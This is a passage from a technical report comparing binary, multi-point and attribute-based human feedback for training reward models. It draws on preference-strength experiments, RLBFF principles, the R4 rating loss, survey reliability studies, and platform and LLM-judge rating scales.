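| 30% | 40.8% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 40.2% |
| 70% | 49.0% | 48.7% | 53.1% | 43.2% |
| 100% | 52.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 47.2% |

With half the data, agreement added 3.3 points to the baseline and stated strength added nothing. With all the data, stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did no better than a random order, which scored 47.7%. Raters in MultiPref also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, so most of the recorded time was not spent choosing. The recorded time correlated with text length (0.47) and hardly at all with agreement (−0.05).

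### What the other three raters cost

Using the agreement signal with 70% of the pairs slightly outperformed Bradley–Terry with all of them. But the agreement signal uses four people's answers per pair and the baseline uses only one, so it needed 2.8 times as many answers in total.

If answers were the only cost, collecting several per pair to measure agreement would be a very poor use of the budget. The price of one answer on every pair would cover four answers on a quarter of the pairs. Agreement scored 37.7% with 20% of the pairs and 41.2% with 30%, far below the 52.6% that the baseline reached with the full set. Agreement saves money only if obtaining a pair costs more than six times as much as having one person judge it. A developer who already has several answers per pair, as in many preference datasets, can use agreement at no extra cost.

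Asking about strength may still be useful despite the gain from agreement, because the agreement score itself includes all four people's stated strengths, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. Kaufmann and colleagues found that changing the weight for slight preferences to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, but they did not try a version that ignored strength altogether.

One person's choice between "slight" and "clear" may be too noisy, since people draw that line in different places. Having only two labels also limits the rankings, because comparisons in a group can only be ranked if their labels differ. Slight preferences were more common than clear ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different label and contributed only a plain Bradley–Terry term. Agreement scores take more values and allowed rankings of 4.6 comparisons on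 average. Longer rankings don't fully explain the advantage of agreement scores, however, because these scores still beat the baseline when the team limited their rankings to two comparisons.

Agreement among raters and the strength of their stated preferences also measure different things. If all raters slightly prefer the same response, they agree completely on which is better, but each reports a weak preference. RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a model picks the response that is better by a fixed standard, so knowing which labels are reliable is likely to improve scores more than knowing how strong people's preferences are.

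Extra answers alone were not enough either. When the team trained the Bradley–Terry model on soft labels based on the same four people's answers, its score changed by +0.5 or −0.4 points depending on the formula, and neither change was significant. The ranking loss worked better with the extra answers in this test. Its gain on RewardBench 2 shrank as the team removed strength data, and disappeared when about three-quarters of it was missing.

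### Asking more questions about each item

A developer can also get more detailed feedback by asking about several qualities of each item. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* tested this in 2024 on about 5,000 computer-generated images. Nine people had rated their satisfaction with each image on a four-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings into one score. One reward model learned to predict this score directly. A second model first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum.

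The direct model predicted people's scores on new images better than the two-stage model did. It was also cheaper, assuming each attribute costs as much to collect as an overall score. The two-stage model needs 12 attributes and an overall score for each image, so the budget for 1,300 overall scores would cover only 100 images.

In a second test, people compared the images that each model scored highest from a generated set. They preferred the direct model's image in 25.6% of votes and the two-stage model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5%. The direct model predicted scores better, but people did not clearly prefer the images it selected.

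The assumption that each attribute takes as long to judge as overall quality overstated the time needed for most attributes. People took 52.7 seconds to say which of two images was better overall, but only 12.8 to 24.1 seconds for each of seven attributes. The eighth, distortion, took 56.1 seconds. Together the eight questions took about three and a half times as long as the overall judgement. Some of that time yielded almost no information, since people were unsure which image was funnier in 98.6% of votes and which was more disturbing in 83.2%.

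This result provides little evidence about how two-point ratings compare with five-point ratings. The "coarse" score was an average of nine four-point ratings, which is already a detailed label. AI models supplied the attribute labels, which may differ from the labels people would give for distortion or photorealism. The attributes may also have been the wrong ones.

The researchers tested the last possibility with an artificial target whose relevant attributes they knew. A decision tree labeled each image good or bad by checking in turn whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling, and chaotic. A model that learned these three attributes did better than one trained only on the final label. Adding the other image attributes helped little, and a model with only the irrelevant ones did much worse. A "bad" label does not show which check an image failed, so labels for each check give the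 model additional information, though in practice a developer rarely knows the checks in advance.

### Yes-or-no principles

One way to avoid this problem is to let raters choose what to comment on. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from a dataset in which up to three people had written a paragraph about each of two chatbot responses. A language model extracted principles from these comments, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and recorded whether the response satisfied each one. The final data contained 1,414 distinct principles.

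The team chose yes-or-no answers over a five-point scale because people disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. They expected more disagreement about narrow qualities, where raters would have to separate "concise" from "very concise". They also dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly satisfied.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on these answers and compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mostly test whether a reward model recognises correct responses.

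| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness as the only principle | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles in training, only accuracy in testing | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles in training and testing | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Asking many simple questions works better than asking for a single overall judgement, but on JudgeBench most of the gain came from telling the model at test time which principle suited each category of question. When the principle was accuracy for every category, the model's lead over Bradley–Terry shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. On RM-Bench, it kept two-thirds of its lead.

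Wang and colleagues also used the principles to train a 32-billion-parameter chatbot, which raised its score on the second version of the Arena Hard benchmark from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5%. The principles may not explain the whole difference, because their reward model also reasoned step by step before judging, unlike the Bradley–Terry model.

Requiring agreement between annotators also reduces the amount of data. The team kept a principle only if everyone who commented on a response had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. A looser definition of "similar" left 95,000 principles and lowered the JudgeBench score to 72.3%, while a stricter one left 11,000 and lowered it to 73.7%. The looser definition left nearly three times as much data,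 but this did not make up for including more principles that only one person had noticed.

The comparison holds the responses constant but not the cost of the labels. The comments were 50 to 250 words long, and writing one takes far longer than choosing A or B. Extracting principles is a good way to get more out of comments a developer already has. It is less clear whether a developer should pay for new comments, because the same money would buy preferences on many more responses.

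### Rating one clip or comparing two

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people to train simulated robots by judging video clips of one to two seconds. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. On average, they gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 choices per minute, which is about 421 ratings or 261 choices in half an hour.

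The robots learned from ratings about as well as, or better than, they did from choices. People also found rating less demanding and less discouraging than choosing. Because there were only two possible ratings, the study shows an advantage of judging clips one at a time, not of using a finer scale.

One of the researchers separately rated clips on scales of two to eight points. Scales of three to seven points worked better than those of two or eight, but each scale had only three runs. In simulations with perfectly consistent ratings, more points helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one. Rater noise can't explain the second result, since the simulated ratings had none. The team suspects the cause was how it divided the range of rewards into points.

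The training method may also have wasted some of the detail in the ratings. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* predicts a total reward between 0 and 1 for each clip, divides that range into one interval per rating, and trains the model to put each clip in the right interval. The loss seems to take the order of the ratings into account, because the intervals are in order along a single scale. With five equal intervals and a typical setting for noise, the loss is 1.7 for a clip placed in the middle of the next interval down and 11.1 for a clip placed three intervals too low. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues instead that the loss ignores the order and so treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1.

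In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) raise a better objection, which is that the older loss pulls all clips with the same rating towards the middle of their interval, even if some are better than others. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If clips rated 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The model can give clips with the same rating different rewards without increasing the loss.

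The experiments compared R4 with the older rating method and three methods that learn from pairwise choices, on six simulated tasks. Every method received the same number of answers. The table shows the final reward on a scale up to 1,000, averaged over five runs.

| Task | R4 | Older rating method | Best pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
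| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 beat the best pairwise method on all six tasks, but the older rating method lost to that pairwise method on four of them. Collecting ratings therefore gave no advantage without a suitable method for learning from them.

For the same number of answers, the pairwise methods would have needed a larger budget, with twice as much viewing, because each choice involves watching two clips. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, 100 choices would take as long as about 161 ratings. On the other hand, the simulated ratings were unrealistically good. A program derived them from the true reward and, early in training, used up to 17 levels on some tasks without mistakes. People rating on that many levels would be slower and less consistent.

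Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, who could choose how many rating levels to use. The participants used 4 to 12, and some levels ended up with only one clip. From 100 ratings per person, R4 trained a hopping robot to an average reward of 1,410, compared with 724 for the older rating method. The test did not include pairwise choices, so it doesn't show whether people's finer ratings are more useful than the choices they could have made in the same time.

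## How people, platforms and AI developers use fine scales

The theoretical gains from finer scales depend on raters being able to use every point consistently. If people can't tell a 7 from an 8, the difference between those ratings is noise. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1920s, mostly by checking how consistently people answer on scales of different lengths.

### Reliability and the number of points

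Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects of the service on eleven different scales, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The table shows how strongly the two sets of ratings correlated.

The last column comes from *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), in which 3,434 Taiwanese school students rated their interest in various careers. The column shows how consistently students answered ten questions about each of six types of career, averaged over the six types.

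| Points on the scale | Same person, weeks apart (Preston and Colman) | Same person, similar questions (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | – |
| 3 | 0.86 | – |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 20 | – | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Continuous line | – | 0.88 |

A reliability of 0.88 means that about 12% of the variation in ratings is unstable. In Preston and Colman's data, this share fell to 6% on the nine-point scale and rose to 10% on the 101-point scale. The format may have caused the rise, because people wrote down a number on the 101-point scale but circled one on the others.

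Even the two-point scale did fairly well, probably because the places differed so much. A third of the respondents gave the place they rated an overall score of 25 or less out of 100, and another third gave more than 80. Two competent chatbot answers are much harder to tell apart than places that differ this much. The respondents disliked short scales. When asked how well each scale let them express their feelings, they gave the two-point scale 18 out of 100, the five-point scale 64 and the ten-point scale 76.

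Yang and colleagues estimate that gains in reliability slow after seven or eight points, but their longest scales were still the most reliable. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) reports no gain beyond six points, even for a continuous line, in a personality test that 1,358 students took on randomly assigned scales. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies underrated continuous scales by cutting the line into categories before the analysis. This can't explain much when the categories are narrow, because even 20 points keep 99% of the information under a normal distribution, and one study they cite used 51.

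A more likely explanation is that stable habits in using the scale also raise reliability. A student who sets every slider to about 80% will look very consistent, whatever the question. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites evidence that such habits can account for up to 25% of the variation in scores and artificially raise reliability. In the 2019 personality study, scores from scales with two to five points were less precise, but their links to outside measures did not follow the same pattern, so the extra points did not clearly make the scores more useful.

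A rater's consistent harshness matters even more in AI training data than in questionnaires. A reward model has to learn differences between responses, and the rater's harshness obscures them. A questionnaire measures differences between people, so the same harshness can be mistaken for part of the result.

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated what happens if people make larger errors on longer scales. In one scenario, true opinions have a standard deviation of 1, and reporting errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a five-point scale and 1.0 on a 20-point scale. In their model, the correlation between ratings and true opinions is then about 0.93 with five points and 0.69 with 20. If the standard deviation of the errors stayed at 0.25, the correlation with 20 points would be 0.96.

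The surveys suggest that real errors grow much more slowly than in this scenario, since reliability fell only slightly at 101 points in one study and rose in the other. The usual advice is still to use a moderate number of points. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises a well-known review by Cox, who advised against two or three points and saw no benefit in more than nine.

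### The same question twice

In the Thai survey used for the aggregation experiment, every rater answered 22 of the questions twice. Kagrecha and colleagues report that the average rater's answers changed by 1.54 points on the eleven-point scale. Individual raters' averages ranged from 0.45 to 4.18 points, with half between 1.04 and 1.84.

A rater who picked each of the eleven points at random with equal probability would change their answer by 3.64 points on average from one rating to the next, so the least steady rater was no more consistent than chance. Kagrecha and colleagues kept this rater's answers in the data.

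As a rough estimate, if the errors are normal and independent, an average movement of 1.54 points implies an error variance of about 1.9. Rounding answers to steps of width w adds about w²/12. Merging the eleven points into five, each 2.2 points wide, raises the variance to about 2.2, and merging them into two raises it to roughly 4.3. For this average rater, going from two points to five removes about half of the error variance, and going from five to eleven removes about another 15%. The extra points still contain some information, but the rater's own inconsistency hides most of it.

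Coarsening does less harm when a score is the sum of many answers, because the rounding errors partly cancel. *Comparison of two rating scales with the orofacial esthetic scale* describes a seven-question survey about the appearance of people's teeth and face. Reducing its eleven-point answers to five points hardly lowered its reliability, although each score became somewhat less precise. Rounding errors can't cancel this way when a dataset has only one rating per chatbot answer.

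### Harsh raters and raters who avoid extremes

Random errors average out over many raters or items, but a rater's habits return with every rating. These four invented raters agree completely about which answers are better:

| Chatbot answer | Ordinary rater | Harsh rater | Avoids extremes | Prefers extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadful | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Poor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fair | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
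| Good | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Excellent | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Adding one point to the harsh rater's scores corrects all of them except the first. Scores from the rater who avoids extremes need to be stretched away from the middle, and scores from the rater who prefers extremes need to be shrunk toward it. Each of these two raters gives "good" and "excellent" the same score, so no correction can separate them.

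Many people favour or avoid the extremes of a rating scale. Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, had 7,042 online workers answer eight questions about their well-being on a scale of four, six or eleven points. A statistical model sorted people by how they used the scale. When the scale was assigned, fewer than half used it in the ordinary way, and the others favoured the extremes or avoided them. When people could choose among the three scales, the ordinary group grew by 12 to 15 percentage points, to between 55% and 58%.

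Some rating habits come from an awkward scale, but others come from the rater and last for years. A longer scale may bring out more of these habits. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites a study by Chang in which habits accounted for a larger share of the variation in ratings on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. The extra detail then reflects the rater as well as the item, so it helps only a method that can tell the two apart.

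Correcting for differences between raters can also backfire when each person has rated only a few items. John Langford, who helped run a large machine-learning conference in 2012, tried this with reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful".

### Scores from raters nobody can calibrate

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only each rater's ranking of the items throws away usable information, even when nobody knows how raters distort their scores.

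In the simplest case, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one. A reviewer would always give a better paper a higher score, but may otherwise use the scale in any way, even one that an adversary has picked to mislead. Since nobody has scored both papers, there are no rankings to use, and a method that ignores the scores can only guess which paper is better.

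Wang and Shah's method picks the paper with the higher score with probability

½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Otherwise it picks the other paper. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper a 9 and the worse one an 8, while a harsh reviewer would give them a 4 and a 2:

| Who reviews the better paper | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
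|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 9 | 2 | 7 | 94% |
| Harsh reviewer | 4 | 8 | 4 | 10% |

Always picking the higher score would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it would do no better than a coin toss. The random rule is right 52% of the time because it is more likely to pick the higher score when the gap is large, and the lenient reviewer's score is further ahead when that reviewer has the better paper. The same reasoning works for any two reviewers, because giving one of them the better paper raises that reviewer's score and lowers the other's.

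Only a rule with a random element can guarantee better odds than a coin toss in every such case. Comparing the two papers' mean or median scores doesn't guarantee this, however many reviewers there are. With more reviewers, the guarantee holds if they are paired up, the random rule is applied to each pair and the majority result is used. Wang and Shah also consider ranking more than two items when each reviewer scores two of them. They prove that if all true orders are equally likely beforehand, their method is more likely to find the right one than any method that uses only rankings.

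The guarantee is useful only if raters are badly calibrated. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, the random rule was correct about 62% of the time, whereas picking the higher score is always correct. When one reviewer's scores were far too high, the random rule was correct about 55% of the time and picking the higher score was correct 50% of the time. A developer who knows something about the raters' habits can do much better by modelling those habits.

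The proof also assumes that a reviewer never gives two different papers the same score, which is impossible on a scale with few points. With ties, the rule still beats a coin toss if at least one reviewer would score the two papers differently. If both reviewers would give both papers a 4, the advantage disappears. Coarsening the scores makes such ties more likely.

Wang and Shah limit their claims to careful work such as peer review. They warn that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to collect than scores.

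### Inflated ratings on platforms

On commercial platforms, most people choose the top rating, so the rest of a long scale often goes unused. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) cites studies in which 74% of Airbnb guests gave five stars and the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive ratings. Even if the other 26% of Airbnb ratings were spread evenly over one to four stars, the scale would convey only as much information as one with about two and a half equally popular points. Customers then have to choose between restaurants with averages of 4.8 and 4.9, a difference that may be mostly noise.

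Shan and colleagues mention two reasons people give high ratings: they don't want to hurt sellers, and they tend to return favours when buyers and sellers rate each other. Adding more points below the top of the scale would not remove either reason. A stricter question might do more, because far fewer people will say yes to "Was your experience the best you have ever had?" than to "Did you have a positive experience?"

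### Several yes-or-no questions in place of one

A strict yes-or-no question separates excellent items from good ones but gives a platform little information about the rest. Shan and colleagues therefore propose asking different users different questions, and prove that this improves the ranking of items.

The method replaces any single question with an easier one for half of the users and a harder one for the other half. If a share p of users would say yes to the original question, the share is 2p for the easier one (at most 100%) and 2p − 1 for the harder one (at least 0%). The table shows the effect on two answers, one to each new question.

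| Yes to the original question | Yes to the easier question | Yes to the harder question | Variance of two answers, before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Each item's expected number of yes answers doesn't change, so better items still get more of them, but chance affects the count less.

The best arrangement gives each user a different threshold and spaces the thresholds evenly over the range of quality. With four users, one is asked whether the item is better than 20% of all items, and the others are asked the same about 40%, 60% and 80%. An item that is better than 70% of the others gets three yes answers and one no, which places it in the fourth of five groups, as a single five-point rating would.

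Shan and colleagues measure success by the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ten users with ten thresholds score 0.91. The best single question Shan and colleagues found scores about 0.79, and no single question can score above 0.85. If each question can depend on the previous answers, the platform can halve the remaining possibilities each time, so three answers are enough to separate eight groups.

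These figures are based on the assumptions that every user can tell which side of a threshold an item is on and that all users agree. The result for splitting one question into two does not depend on either assumption, if the platform can find questions that produce the right shares. Shan and colleagues describe a test by Garg and Johari, who asked 200 online workers whether short texts were "fair or better", "good or better" and so on. The questions worked as planned except for the worst texts, which the workers could not tell apart as experts had.

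When people disagree, developers can still recover the distribution of opinion by asking yes-or-no questions at different thresholds. If a large population rated a chatbot answer in the same proportions as Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve, 20% would give it a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. Then 80% would say the answer deserves at least a 2, 60% at least a 3, 60% at least a 4, and 20% a 5. A developer can work out the share of people who would give each rating from these four percentages.

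Asking each person only one of the four questions makes the estimates less precise. If 400 people are split evenly among the questions, each percentage is based on 100 answers and has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, compared with at most 2.5 points if all 400 used the five-point scale. The developer also never learns any one person's full rating, which a learned aggregator needs. Shan and colleagues compare several binary questions with a single one, so their result doesn't support replacing a five-point scale that people use well.

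### What AI developers collect and what they use

AI developers have often collected finer answers than their training methods used. Kagrecha and colleagues list six papers from 2017 to 2024 in which researchers collected human feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points. They include OpenAI's work on summarisation and on WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, along with Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The usual training loss ignores how strong a preference is. Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 to account for preference strength, but dropped it afterwards.

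All of these models are now old, and more recent research on reward models has moved towards both yes-or-no principles and ordinal regression on seven levels.

Many ratings now come from language models, which don't necessarily use scales as people do. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the study tested the range of the scale rather than the number of points.

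The students' average ratings were about equally reliable on all three ranges, between 0.94 and 0.96. These figures are high largely because each average covers 12 students, and the equivalent reliability for a single student is only about 0.57 to 0.65. The students' average agreed most closely with the models' average on the 0 to 5 range (0.85) and least closely on the 0 to 10 range (0.81). Agreement on the widest range was in between (0.84), so the differences may well be due to chance.

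The models' own consistency depended more on the task. On larger sets of items, Li and colleagues converted each model's scores from the three ranges to a common scale and compared them. Agreement averaged 0.95 for judging whether a text was toxic, but 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers, and was as low as 0.48 for one model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. A developer who changes the range in a grading prompt still has reason to check whether the old and new scores agree once converted to a common scale.

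The popularity of a scale is poor evidence of how well models learn from it, because companies and survey organisations also have to consider speed, familiarity and comparison with older data. Amazon uses five points, the film site IMDb uses ten, and large opinion surveys mostly use four to seven. Binary labels are convenient for AI developers because they fit the standard loss without margins, weights or thresholds to choose, and make it easy to combine datasets that used different scales.

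Kagrecha and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which learning from eleven-point feedback earned higher rewards than learning from binary feedback. They also cite a large study of geopolitical forecasting in which people made more accurate predictions when they could state finer probabilities. The forecasting study could test whether the finer distinctions were real because the correct answers eventually became known, but ratings of helpfulness can't be checked this way.
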